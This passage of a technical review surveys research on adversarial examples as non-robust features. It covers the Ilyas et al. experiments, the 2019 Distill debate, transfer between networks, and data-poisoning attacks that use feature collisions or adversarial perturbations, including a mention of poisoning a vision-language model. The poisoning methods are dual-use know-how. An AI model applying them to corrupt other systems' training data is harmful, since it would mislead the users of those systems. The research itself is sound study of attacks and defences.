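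D_NR differs from a set of poisons because x₀ was random rather than a chosen picture of concept A, and because the valid brightness range was the only limit on how much it could change. The finished pictures still tended to look more like x₀ than like x, but without a tighter limit it is hard to be sure that nothing of x is visible in them.

The most important difference between a picture in D_NR and a clean-label poison is the label. A picture in D_NR has the label of the photograph whose features it imitates, so a person would usually call it mislabelled. A clean-label poison has the label of the photograph it looks like. A network trained on D_NR therefore learns correct answers about B from pictures that look like something else, while a poisoned network learns a wrong answer from the same kind of picture.

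Even so, D_NR gives direct evidence that collisions capture something that pictures of the same class share. The new network started from random weights and had no access to g, so it could learn about the imitated class only from the pixels. Networks with a different architecture gave the same results. If the collisions had each exploited a quirk of g, training on them would not have helped other networks classify real photographs.

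### Perturbed images with the wrong labels

Two further datasets had a strict pixel limit. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image x, picked a target class t, and searched within the limit for the change that made an ordinary classifier most confident of t:

x_adv = arg min L(x′, t) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε

Here L is the classifier's loss with t as the correct label. Each altered picture was stored under the label t. The limit on the alteration was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs of animals into nine groups. The pictures in these sets were altered toward a label rather than toward the embedding of a particular photograph, as in D_NR.

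In D_rand the target is a random class. In D_det it is always the next class on the list, so cats are labeled "deer" and deer are labeled "dog". New networks trained on these sets had the following accuracy on ordinary, correctly labeled test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Almost all the images the networks were trained on had labels that a person would consider wrong, yet the networks were right far more often than the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10.

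Engstrom and colleagues explained why this counts against the view that perturbations exploit faults. If a classifier puts weight on a feature unrelated to the classes, an attacker can move images across its boundary by changing that feature. But a new network trained on those images would learn to rely on the same useless feature and do no better than chance on real photographs.

Networks trained on D_rand can also learn from robust features, an effect that *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured. For example, a robust feature might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a budget that can shift it by 0.1. The feature is useless at first because the labels are random. If the attacker then pushes every image slightly towards its assigned label, the feature becomes slightly correlated with the labels, and a network can learn from that. When Ilyas and colleagues built D_rand with an adversarially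 trained classifier, which should not supply non-robust features, networks still reached 25.2% accuracy.

D_det closes the loophole because its robust features indicate the wrong class. The pictures labelled "deer" show cats. A network that learned from the visible content would call test cats "deer" and do worse than chance on the true labels. That content fits the training labels perfectly, so the network could have used it. Instead, the network gave the true label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%. When an adversarially trained classifier supplied the perturbations, the pattern reversed, with 5.8% true labels and 65.5% shifted ones. D_det is also evidence against Goh's mixed features. A perturbation would reverse only their fragile, useless part, so a network trained on the result would learn the wrong labels.

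The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 ones. Of the 203 ImageNet categories that make up the nine groups, 118 are dogs, so a classifier that labeled every picture "dog" would score about 58% if every category had equally many test pictures. A network is very unlikely to have learned to do this from D_det, where the dogs carry another group's label. The CIFAR-10 result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected, where networks trained on D_det classified 44% of the pictures correctly and networks trained on D_rand classified 55% correctly.

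If overfitting caused adversarial examples, the perturbations should not teach a new network about unseen photographs. The theory of Schmidt and colleagues also doesn't predict that a perturbed image can serve as a training example of its target class, unless the perturbation budget is so large that no classifier could be robust. Ilyas and colleagues don't regard that theory as wrong, however, because a learner that has to ignore non-robust features gets less information from each picture and so should need more pictures, as the theory predicts.

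Nakkiran (2019) soon constructed adversarial examples that do not use predictive features, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Ilyas et al. (2019) had never claimed that all adversarial examples use them. Researchers have since used training on relabelled perturbations to distinguish the two kinds, for instance in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

### Transfer as a sign of shared features

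If perturbations change features that belong to the data, they should work on any model that has learned the same features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs (VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50). They trained each design on the D_det set made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images to gauge how readily it learns the features the ResNet-50 used. They also trained each design on the original images and counted how often perturbations made with the ResNet-50 fooled it.

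The perturbations more often fooled the designs that learned more from D_det. Accuracy after training on D_det ranged from roughly 25% to 50%, and the transfer rate from roughly 60% to nearly 100%. The relationship also held for targeted transfer, where the second network must give the label the attacker chose. Targeted transfer is closer to what a poisoner needs, and Sabour and colleagues had seldom achieved it.

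Only five designs were tested, and one was the ResNet-50 design that had supplied the perturbations. A design that resembles ResNet-50 might do well on both measures because it computes similar things, whatever the data contain. Training on D_det makes this less likely to be the full explanation, since sharing useless quirks with the ResNet-50 would not help a design classify real photographs. The hypothesis also allows for differences between designs. Engstrom and colleagues said that some predictive features might be learnable only by certain architectures, and that not every model has to use the brittle features in a dataset.

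### Why a perturbation carries information about a class

Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can learn from perturbations but did not prove why. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave a proof for networks with one hidden layer and training images that are nearly at right angles to one another, as vectors in many dimensions often are. After long training, such a network classifies a new image z by the sign of

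Σₙ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩

where the xₙ are the training images, the yₙ their labels, the λₙ positive weights, and ⟨xₙ, z⟩ measures how closely z matches xₙ. The best perturbation towards the +1 class within a Euclidean limit is then

η = ε · Σₙ λₙ yₙ xₙ / ‖Σₙ λₙ yₙ xₙ‖

This is a faint overlay of all the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. It looks like noise because so many images overlap.

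When a new network learns from images perturbed in this way, both the mislabelled pictures and the perturbations shape its boundary. The perturbations reproduce the original boundary, while the influence of the pictures largely cancels out if the labels are assigned at random. For a test image that weakly resembles many of the N training images, the perturbations outweigh the pictures by a factor that grows like √N. But if a test image closely resembles one training image, the network can give it that image's wrong label.

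*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), by the same team, extended the result to wide two-layer networks and any data distribution. In the earlier paper, the team deliberately left open whether the features in a perturbation are robust or non-robust. Their proof therefore supports the claim that perturbations contain class information, but does not establish whether that information is brittle.

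### Why ordinary training settles on brittle features

The loss does not reward robust or non-robust features over the other kind, so something else must explain why networks rely on non-robust features when robust ones are available. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2025) attributes this to how quickly a network learns each kind.

They model an image as a set of patches. A few patches contain a strong signal *u* for the class, such as a cat's ears, and all the others contain a weak signal *v* buried in noise. The attacker's budget is about the size of the weak signal. It is enough to erase *v* and write in the *v* of another class, but far too small to remove *u*. The network learns filters of roughly the form

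w ≈ A·u + B·v

and training starts with A and B both close to zero. If *u* has strength α in the patches where it occurs and *v* has strength β, then in each early step A grows in proportion to A² Σα³ and B in proportion to B² Σβ³, with each sum running over the patches that contain the signal. Growth feeds on itself, so the coefficient with the larger sum pulls away. In their simulation, one patch had a strong signal of 2 and fifteen had a weak signal of 1, which makes the sums 8 and 15. The weak signal won. Once *v* alone gives the right answers, the loss is almost zero and training has little reason left to increase A.

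Li and Li proved that a two-layer network trained this way classifies nearly all new images correctly, but that a small perturbation fools it on nearly all of them. The perturbation swaps one class's weak signal for another's. It doesn't depend on the particular network, which would explain both why it transfers between networks and why the attacker can choose the target. Under adversarial training, *v* also grows at first, but it stops helping once the attacker can erase it, and *u* then takes over. In the simulation, this happened after about 150 of the 1,000 passes through the data.

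The outcome depends on the assumption that the weak signals together outweigh the strong ones. With two strong patches instead of one, the sums in the simulation would have been 16 and 14. Li and Li checked the prediction on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, by measuring how well networks in training classified collisions like those in D_NR and D_R. Networks in ordinary training did better on the pictures made with an ordinary encoder, while those in adversarial training did better on the pictures made with a robust one. This agrees with the theory, though it isn't very surprising that networks do best on features taken from networks trained the same way.

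*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang et al., 2026) describes networks that start with coarse, robust patterns and later come to exploit brittle ones. This differs somewhat from Li and Li's account, in which networks barely begin to learn the robust features. In both accounts, the trained network relies on brittle features.

Training longer is unlikely to help. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, ordinary training eventually reaches a robust solution. But the gap to the best margin shrinks only like 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

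### What the hypothesis answers

A small enough change exists because an encoder learns to stretch the directions that help it tell images apart, even if the pixels vary little along them. In the two-value example, a change that covers a fifth of the distance in pixels can cover three quarters of the distance in the embedding. This learned stretching cannot explain the collisions that Sabour and colleagues found in untrained networks. Li and Li cite several proofs that untrained networks also have adversarial examples.

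The hypothesis better explains why the change can reach a chosen concept. If every class has its own brittle patterns, the attacker can add B's patterns to the picture, and the encoder moves it towards B rather than in a random direction. The hypothesis also suggests that a collision within a tight budget should remain incomplete, because A's robust features are still there. In the two-value example, they account for the remaining 24% of the gap.

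The hypothesis would explain how poisons transfer between encoders with different embedding spaces. If two encoders use the same brittle pattern to recognise B, a picture containing that pattern moves towards B in both, even if they place B in different locations. Transfer should weaken when the encoders' designs or training data differ, as Aghakhani and colleagues found.

The answer on training is the least complete. The four datasets show that networks learn from forged patterns and apply what they learn to photographs the attacker never used. If the pattern of B carries the label "A", a model might well learn to answer "A" whenever an image contains that pattern, including in unaltered pictures of B. That would explain the errors on new check-engine lights.

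In these datasets, however, every picture carried a forged pattern and no genuine picture of B contradicted it. A poisoner adds a few dozen pictures to thousands, many of which may show B with its true label. A poison's label also agrees with its visible content, so a model that can retrain its encoder can fit the poison through the robust features of A and learn nothing about B. A model with a frozen encoder is much less able to do this. The single frog in *Poison Frogs* failed when the whole network was trainable, as one would expect if the network had fitted it through the features of A. Networks don't always do so, since those trained on D_det learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content, even though both fitted the labels equally well.

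## 2019 to 2021: the replies to the hypothesis and its first use on poisoned data

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the hypothesis, with replies by Engstrom and colleagues, the same six people as Ilyas and colleagues. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments and that no attempt failed. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been sceptical, but each rebuilt the datasets of mislabelled, perturbed images and found the same effect. The dispute was therefore about what the results meant.

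### Perturbations that teach a new network almost nothing

Nakkiran set out to build perturbations that use no predictive features. An ordinary search for a change that makes a classifier call a dog an airplane may pick up real airplane patterns along the way. For example, it may make the picture bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten extra networks of the same design from different random starting weights. The search then looked for a change that fooled the original network f but not the other ten, by minimising

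L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here L is the loss, t the target class and y the true class. The first term falls as f becomes more confident in the target class, and the second falls as the other ten networks become more confident in the true class. A pattern that all the networks use to recognise airplanes would lower the first term but raise the second, so the search tends to avoid it.

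Nakkiran then made two versions of D_det, the dataset in which every image is perturbed towards the next class on the list and labelled as that class. One version used ordinary perturbations and the other used the new ones. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with "transfer" meaning that a newly trained network also gives the target label.

| Perturbation | Fools f | Transfer | True labels learned from D_det | Shifted labels learned from D_det |
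|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, max change 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, max change 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new perturbations fooled f almost every time but rarely fooled another network. A network trained on the perturbed, mislabelled pictures learned to call cats "deer", as a person learning from the same pictures would. It gave the true label far less often than guessing would.

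Engstrom and colleagues replied that this doesn't contradict their hypothesis, because fixing the faults of individual models won't remove adversarial examples as long as models also rely on brittle but predictive features. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, because new networks had failed to learn about the true classes from perturbations designed not to transfer. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of transfer against learning for five network designs, it fell on the same trend line.

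Another part of their reply fits the table less well. They argued that if perturbations contained only small traces of predictive features, networks trained on D_det would learn mostly from the visible content, whereas theirs had learned more from the perturbations. But with ordinary perturbations under the max-change limit, Nakkiran's network did learn more from the visible content, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Networks learned about the true classes from ordinary perturbations in every version of the experiment, but whether they learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content depended on how the researchers made the perturbations.

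The usual collision search follows any direction that brings the embeddings closer, so it probably uses both shared features and faults of the particular encoder. This mixture matters only if the victim uses a different encoder from the attacker's or keeps training the same one.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can become brittle even when the classes are easy to separate robustly. Every picture in his example is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear rule can tell the two classes apart even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. A deep network trained on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels misclassified almost every test picture after a change of 0.01, though it was still robust after a single pass through the data. Nakkiran argued that to fit the wrong labels, the network has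 to give opposite answers to nearly identical pictures, which makes its output change sharply everywhere in response to small changes in the input. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the example, and noted that the network doesn't become vulnerable without the wrong labels or the overfitting. An encoder trained on captions from the web, some of which are wrong, could become brittle in the same way, but only if it trains long enough to fit the wrong captions.

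### How much robust features explain

Perturbations can leak robust features into D_rand, the dataset with random target labels. To measure how much a classifier could learn from this leakage alone, Goh took the ten linear features of a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, one per class, and checked by calculation that they withstand perturbations of Euclidean length 0.25. A linear classifier using only these ten features was right on 23.5% of ordinary test images after training on D_rand. After training on D_det, it was right on 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, because the robust features in D_det are associated with the wrong class.

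Goh describes the first result as 23.5% "out of 88%", but the 88% appears to be a mistake. In the table by Ilyas and colleagues that Goh cites, networks trained on D_rand reach 63.3% on CIFAR-10, and the 87.9% beside it is for Restricted ImageNet. Goh's 44% baseline for D_det does match the CIFAR-10 column. With a baseline of 63.3%, robust features could account for 37% of the accuracy on D_rand instead of 27%, or about a quarter of the accuracy above chance. These are low estimates, since a robust deep network could supply better features than a linear one.

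The correction weakens D_rand as evidence but does not affect D_det. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of what networks learn from D_det. Engstrom and colleagues said the risk of leakage was one of their main reasons for making that dataset.

### What a non-robust feature looks like

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh worked out when a feature is robust in the simplest case, where the feature is a weighted sum of pixel values. Subtract the average image from the data, and write the feature as

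f(x) = a·x / s

where *a* is the list of weights and s is the standard deviation of a·x over the data, so that f has variance 1. A perturbation δ changes y·f(x) by y(a·δ)/s, whatever the image. The attacker can reverse the sign of δ to suit the class, so the worst change is the same for both classes. Let ‖a‖\* be the largest value a·δ can take when δ has size 1. Then

E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] = E[y·f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖\*/s

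Robust usefulness is therefore ordinary usefulness minus the product of the budget and a sensitivity ratio. The ratio is how strongly the feature responds to a perturbation, divided by how much it varies naturally from image to image. ‖a‖\* is the Euclidean length of *a* under a Euclidean limit, and the sum of the absolute values of the weights under the max-change limit.

The formula reproduces the numbers in the earlier two-value example. The brittle value x₂ has usefulness 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.206 over both classes together, so its sensitivity is 4.85. A budget of 0.4 lowers its usefulness by 1.94, to −0.97. The sensitivity of x₁ is 0.71, so the same budget lowers its usefulness from 0.71 to 0.42.

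Goh then looked for useful, non-robust features in real images of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. The candidates were the singular vectors of the data, which are patterns that vary independently and together make up every image. The fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust than the coarse ones, and no single pattern was useful but non-robust. Goh could obtain such a feature only by combining patterns, and found two ways to do so.

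One way to get a useful but brittle feature is to add up many brittle patterns that are each almost useless. Suppose k independent patterns each have usefulness r and sensitivity q under a Euclidean limit. Their sum, rescaled to variance 1, has usefulness r√k, but its sensitivity is still q. With 100 patterns of usefulness 0.08 and sensitivity 10, the combined usefulness is 0.8, and an attack with a budget of 0.1 lowers it to −0.2. Goh considers this closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The linear argument of 2014 describes the same situation.

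The other way is to mix a robust, useful feature with a brittle, useless one. If the robust feature has usefulness 0.9 and sensitivity 0.5, and the useless one is independent of it and has sensitivity 50, an equal mixture has usefulness 0.64 and sensitivity of about 35. A budget of 0.1 then lowers the mixture's usefulness to about −2.9. The definition counts this mixture as a useful, non-robust feature, even though all of its predictive power comes from the robust feature. Goh called this a flaw and said that nobody yet had a concise definition that distinguished the two cases. In an encoder, such a mixture would be a fault that an attacker could use to move the embedding a long way without adding anything that pictures of the target concept have in common.

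Nakkiran went further and called the definition "vacuous", because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. In the black-and-white example, a function could give the right answer for any picture within the normal range of noise and the opposite answer for any picture just outside it. This function is perfectly useful, but a tiny perturbation reverses its answer. Such functions exist for any dataset, so by the definition every dataset has non-robust features.

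Ilyas and colleagues conceded, in a remark added to the final version of their paper, that the definitions don't quite capture the intended idea, and they gave Goh's mixture as the example. These objections weaken the definition more than the experiments. The results on D_det already count against Goh's mixtures, and they also count against Nakkiran's contrived functions, which ordinary training would not find.

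### Superficial cues, style transfer and distillation

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that models rely on superficial correlations in their data and fail when those correlations change, and that non-robust features are one case of this. They cited networks that were given only the finest detail in photographs, which looks plain grey to a person, and still classified half the test images correctly among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They also objected to calling adversarially trained models "robust", since adversarial training had reduced accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that models should withstand much more than small pixel changes. But they replied that most researchers had seen sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would not have, rather than a result of learning useful patterns.

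Reiichiro Nakano's comment was about style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. Like a collision search, it changes pixels until a network's internal values match target values. Nakano found that matching the features of an adversarially trained network gave results that look better to people. Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small change to a picture can move each layer's output, and traced the effect to particular layers. The result agrees with what Ilyas and colleagues saw when they built their datasets from noise.

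*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) challenged the hypothesis more directly by leaving out the perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, used it to label all 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels still classified 49.7% of test images correctly. Wallace also used a classifier of handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the pictures with these labels recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace concluded that training on mislabelled perturbed images is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to copy another from its outputs.

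Engstrom and colleagues replied that their hypothesis predicts this kind of copying. If the first network labels a horse "frog" because the background is green, the second learns that green suggests a frog, which is often right. They also pointed out that the labels on Nakkiran's special perturbations matched the first network's answers, yet a new network trained on them did not recover the first network's behaviour. This is a good answer to the claim that a network can be copied from any set of its answers. But Wallace's results show that learning from wrong labels is not by itself evidence of hidden patterns in a perturbation.

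### From mislabelled images to poisoned ones

At the end of the same comment, Nakkiran derived a poisoning attack from D_det without running a new experiment. In D_det, the perturbed images of each class y are labeled y + 1, and a network trained on them predicted the true label for 43.7% of ordinary test images. Renaming the classes does not affect training, so one can subtract 1 from every label. The perturbed training images then have their true label, y, but the network predicts y − 1 for 43.7% of test images, classifying cats as birds and dogs as deer. The original network predicted y + 1 for 16.2% of test images. After the renaming, these are the images it classifies correctly, so its accuracy would be 16.2%.

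Each class in this attack corresponds to both concepts in the low-fuel example. A training image of a cat is correctly labeled "cat" but contains the brittle pattern of a deer. The network learns to classify images with the deer pattern as "cat", so it also classifies ordinary images of deer as "cat".

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, using a network they had trained on clean data, and kept the true labels. A new network trained on these images correctly classified 6.25% of ordinary test images, compared with 94.56% after training on clean data. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only to 90.52%.

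On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the perturbations reduced accuracy more when they were aimed at a specific wrong class. Accuracy fell from 66.56% to 36.63% when each perturbation only had to cause some error, and to 1.45% when all images of a class were pushed towards the same wrong class. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted perturbations push images towards only a few classes, which makes them poor predictors of an image's label, so networks don't learn to use them.

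Several of their tests bear on what the poisoned networks had learned:

- The networks fitted the poisoned training images almost perfectly, with 99.99% accuracy. On the clean versions of the same images, a ResNet-18 network was right only 6.16% of the time.
- The errors followed the perturbations. If the images of dogs had perturbations towards "cat", the poisoned network called ordinary cats "dogs".
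- Giving each poisoned image the label of the class it imitated raised accuracy on ordinary test images from 6.25% to between 76% and 79%.
- Perturbations made with an adversarially trained network, which should contain few non-robust features, hardly worked as poison. Accuracy stayed at 81.79%.

Fowl and colleagues also tested the distillation explanation. They used their CIFAR-10 network to label photographs of house numbers, which contain none of the CIFAR-10 objects, and trained new networks on the labelled photographs. These networks reached 30% to 41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above chance but far below the 74% to 79% reached by networks trained on relabelled poisons with the same type of label. Distillation therefore explains part of the effect, and something in the perturbed images explains the rest.

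One variation on the relabelling test left out all the images of cats. The network still learned to recognise cats from perturbed pictures of another class that were labelled "cat". It failed to recognise frogs, because only the missing cat pictures had been labelled "frog", and it tended to call them "trucks", the label on the perturbed frog pictures. The network had therefore learned something about cats from brittle patterns alone, and had also learned something about frogs from the visible content of mislabelled pictures.

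### Brittle patterns or simple markers

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, used non-robust features to explain mathematically why such poisons work. In their model, an image has one strong value, which averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and d weak values, which average η and −η. All of them vary at random with standard deviation σ. An attacker who can shift each value by 2η can reverse the average of every weak value while leaving the labels correct. The best classifier for the poisoned data gives each value a weight equal to its poisoned average. Its accuracy on clean images is then

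Φ[ (1 − dη²) / (σ√(1 + dη²)) ]

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. With σ = 1, η = 0.01 and 40,000 weak values, the accuracy is 9%, compared with 98.7% after training on clean data. The attacker has moved each value by 0.02, a fiftieth of its normal random variation. A classifier that used only the strong value would have an accuracy of 84%, however the attacker changed the weak ones.

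This suggests adversarial training as a defence, since it discourages reliance on the weak values. Tao and colleagues proved more generally that if every poisoned image lies within the perturbation budget of the clean one, the error on clean data can't exceed the adversarial error on the poisoned data. Reducing the adversarial error therefore limits the error on clean data. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of poison, including the one Nakkiran had derived. With a budget of 8/255, that poison reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.62% to 15.70%. Adversarial training on the same poisoned images raised it to 84.18%, close to the 85.18% that adversarial training reaches on clean data.

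According to *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022), adversarial training with the usual budget may no longer make a model robust if the poisons are designed to undermine its robustness rather than its ordinary accuracy.

One of Tao and colleagues' poisons complicates the explanation. They drew a random pattern for each class and added it to every image of that class, without using any trained network. The patterns could contain no information about cats or deer, yet the poison reduced accuracy to 10.12%. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu (2021) explained that in many poisoned datasets, a simple linear classifier can predict an image's label from the perturbation alone, so a network can fit the labels using the perturbations and needs to learn little else. Yu made artificial perturbations with this property, and they did as much damage as carefully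 designed ones. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses the same principle to build poisons with only linear classifiers.

A poison that ruins a network's accuracy may therefore contain no natural features of any class. The kind of error the network makes is better evidence of what the poison contains. If a network depends on arbitrary markers, its accuracy on clean photographs, which have no markers, should be near chance, and this fits the 10.12%. Fowl and colleagues' networks did worse than chance, mistook particular classes for others, and learned the true classes once the labels matched the perturbations. Arbitrary markers would not produce those results, so these poisons very probably contained patterns of the wrong class. Those patterns may also have served as convenient markers.

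### Why a few collisions are a different case

These attacks alter the whole training set, whereas a collision attack adds a few dozen images to thousands of clean ones. This difference greatly affects overall accuracy. When Fowl and colleagues poisoned all but a tenth of CIFAR-10, a network trained on everything reached 85.34% accuracy, slightly more than the 82.30% it reached when trained on the clean tenth alone. With half the data clean, the two figures were 92.20% and 92.48%. The poisoned images did almost no harm once the network also had clean examples of every class. Tao and colleagues also found that adding clean images weakened their poisons.

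By this measure, a few dozen poisons should have no effect. But an attacker who uses collisions wants errors on one concept, so the number of clean images of that concept matters more than the size of the clean set. Fowl and colleagues came closest to this situation in a test on face recognition. They altered all the photographs of 50 people and left those of 10,525 others unchanged, so no clean photographs of the 50 remained to correct the false association. The model's accuracy on those 50 people fell from 86% to 8%, even though nearly all the training data were clean.

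In the face test, the errors fell on the same people whose photographs Fowl and colleagues had altered. But in a collision attack the errors have to fall on concept B, and correctly captioned pictures of B weaken the attack. Xu and colleagues' low-fuel poisons would presumably be less effective in a dataset with many correctly captioned pictures of check-engine lights.

The poisoned networks in these experiments also started from random weights, so they had to learn the brittle patterns during training. That is easy when every image of a class contains one and much harder when only a few dozen do. LLaVA-1.5 starts with an encoder that already responds to such patterns, and only the layers after it have to learn to associate them with the wrong words. A few collisions might therefore be enough to teach it a mistake that a network trained from scratch would need thousands of poisoned images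 to learn.

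## 2021 to 2026: real features, shortcuts or faults of a single model

The replies of 2019 left little doubt that a new network can learn about real photographs from perturbations. They did not settle what the non-robust features in those perturbations respond to, or which other models rely on the same ones. If the features are small pieces of recognisable things, most good encoders should pick up some of them. If they are side effects of one way of training, a collision poison made for one type of encoder should fail on another. Three groups studied these questions between 2021 and 2026, and their conclusions seem hard to combine.

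### Pieces of recognisable things

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, considered two things a non-robust feature might respond to. One is a small part of something a person would recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. The other is an artefact, a pattern that happens to occur in photographs of dogs but has nothing to do with what dogs look like. Either could look like noise in a perturbation.

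To find out, they trained networks on their own versions of D_rand and D_det, the sets of perturbed images with wrong labels, so that the networks would learn mainly non-robust features. They then tested these networks on pictures in which only robust features indicate the label, made from the real test photographs with an adversarially trained classifier, in the same way as D_R. These pictures would not contain artefacts that the robust classifier ignores, so a network that relied only on such artefacts should do no better than guessing.

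The table gives the networks' accuracy. ε is the Euclidean length of perturbation that the classifier was adversarially trained to withstand. ImageNet-9 consists of small ImageNet photographs in nine animal groups.

| Training set | Original test images | Test pictures, ε = 1/4 | ε = 1/2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, D_rand | 46.8% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, D_det | 21.9% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
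| ImageNet-9, D_rand | 49.2% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, D_det | 38.3% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

The D_det rows matter most because robust features can leak into D_rand. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on D_det beat guessing by only 3 to 4 percentage points, but that is far more than chance would produce with 10,000 test pictures. It is also a minimum, because the visible content of D_det trains a network toward the wrong answers. The ImageNet-9 figures are about twice the 11% expected from guessing among nine groups, though 11% may be too low a baseline because dogs dominate these groups, as they do in Restricted ImageNet.

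So at least some non-robust features respond to pieces of meaningful patterns, which is all that Springer and colleagues claimed. The experiment cannot show what share of non-robust features do.

### What different networks have in common

A network can recognize a dog from any of many small features. One network might learn the texture of the nose and another the edge of an ear, and both would classify dogs correctly. Springer and colleagues therefore expected two ordinary networks to share fewer features than an ordinary network shares with one that has learned larger patterns. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures that matched the embeddings of other ResNet-50 networks. It classified 58.3% correctly when the other network was also ordinary, 79.9% when the other network had learned to withstand very small perturbations (ε = 1/16), and 56.3% when it had learned to withstand larger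 ones (ε = 1).

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), the same three researchers repeated the comparison on ImageNet, this time using what are in effect feature collisions. They altered each of 990 photographs ten times, once for each of ten target photographs, so that a ResNet-50 gave the altered picture nearly the same embedding as its target. No colour value changed by more than 16 levels out of 255. They then passed all 9,900 altered pictures to other networks and measured the cosine similarity between each picture's embedding and its target's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

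With an ordinary ResNet-50, the average similarity was 0.28 on a revised version of the same design and 0.07 on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. With a slightly robust ResNet-50 (ε = 0.5), the figures rose to 0.51 and 0.21. They fell again with very robust networks, which Springer and colleagues suspect ignore many of the patterns ordinary networks use. The figures are only comparable within one receiving network, because networks differ in how similar their representations of unrelated photographs are.

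Attacks aimed at a specific label showed the same pattern. Those made with the ordinary ResNet-50 caused the vision transformer to predict that label 3.9% of the time and CLIP to predict it 0.4% of the time. With a slightly robust source model (ε = 1), the rates were 36.0% and 26.7%.

On this evidence, a collision found on one ordinary encoder mostly uses patterns that encoders of other designs do not share, and the patterns they do share tend to be somewhat less brittle. This changes the 2019 account of transfer, which was that models learn the same brittle patterns.

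### Other ways of training an encoder

All the networks that supplied perturbations in these experiments had been trained on labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks trained in other ways. Their concern came from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a meaningless marker to the training images of one class and the model learns to recognise the class by that marker. The marker helps with classification but is not a real property of the class. They argued that a real feature should help whatever the training method.

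They compared supervised learning with three methods that use no labels:

- Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same picture and different embeddings to different pictures.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion training adds noise to a picture and trains the network to remove it.

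Li and colleagues built a robust and a non-robust dataset from supervised classifiers, much as Ilyas and colleagues had. They trained an encoder on each dataset with each method, added a linear layer that learned the labels, and measured accuracy on ordinary test images. Write U(g, T) for the accuracy that method T reaches on a dataset containing only features of kind g, and U(T) for its accuracy after training on the original images. The relative usefulness of g under T is

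R(g, T) = U(g, T) / U(T)

and the overall score is the lowest value of R(g, T) among the four methods. A score of 1 means that the features are as good as complete photographs under every method. On CIFAR-10, guessing would score a little over 0.1.

Robust features scored 0.791 on CIFAR-10 and non-robust features scored 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. The relative usefulness of non-robust features on Tiny-ImageNet was 0.645 under supervised training, compared with 0.141 under diffusion training. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", patterns that help a network trained in one way but are of little use to networks trained in other ways.

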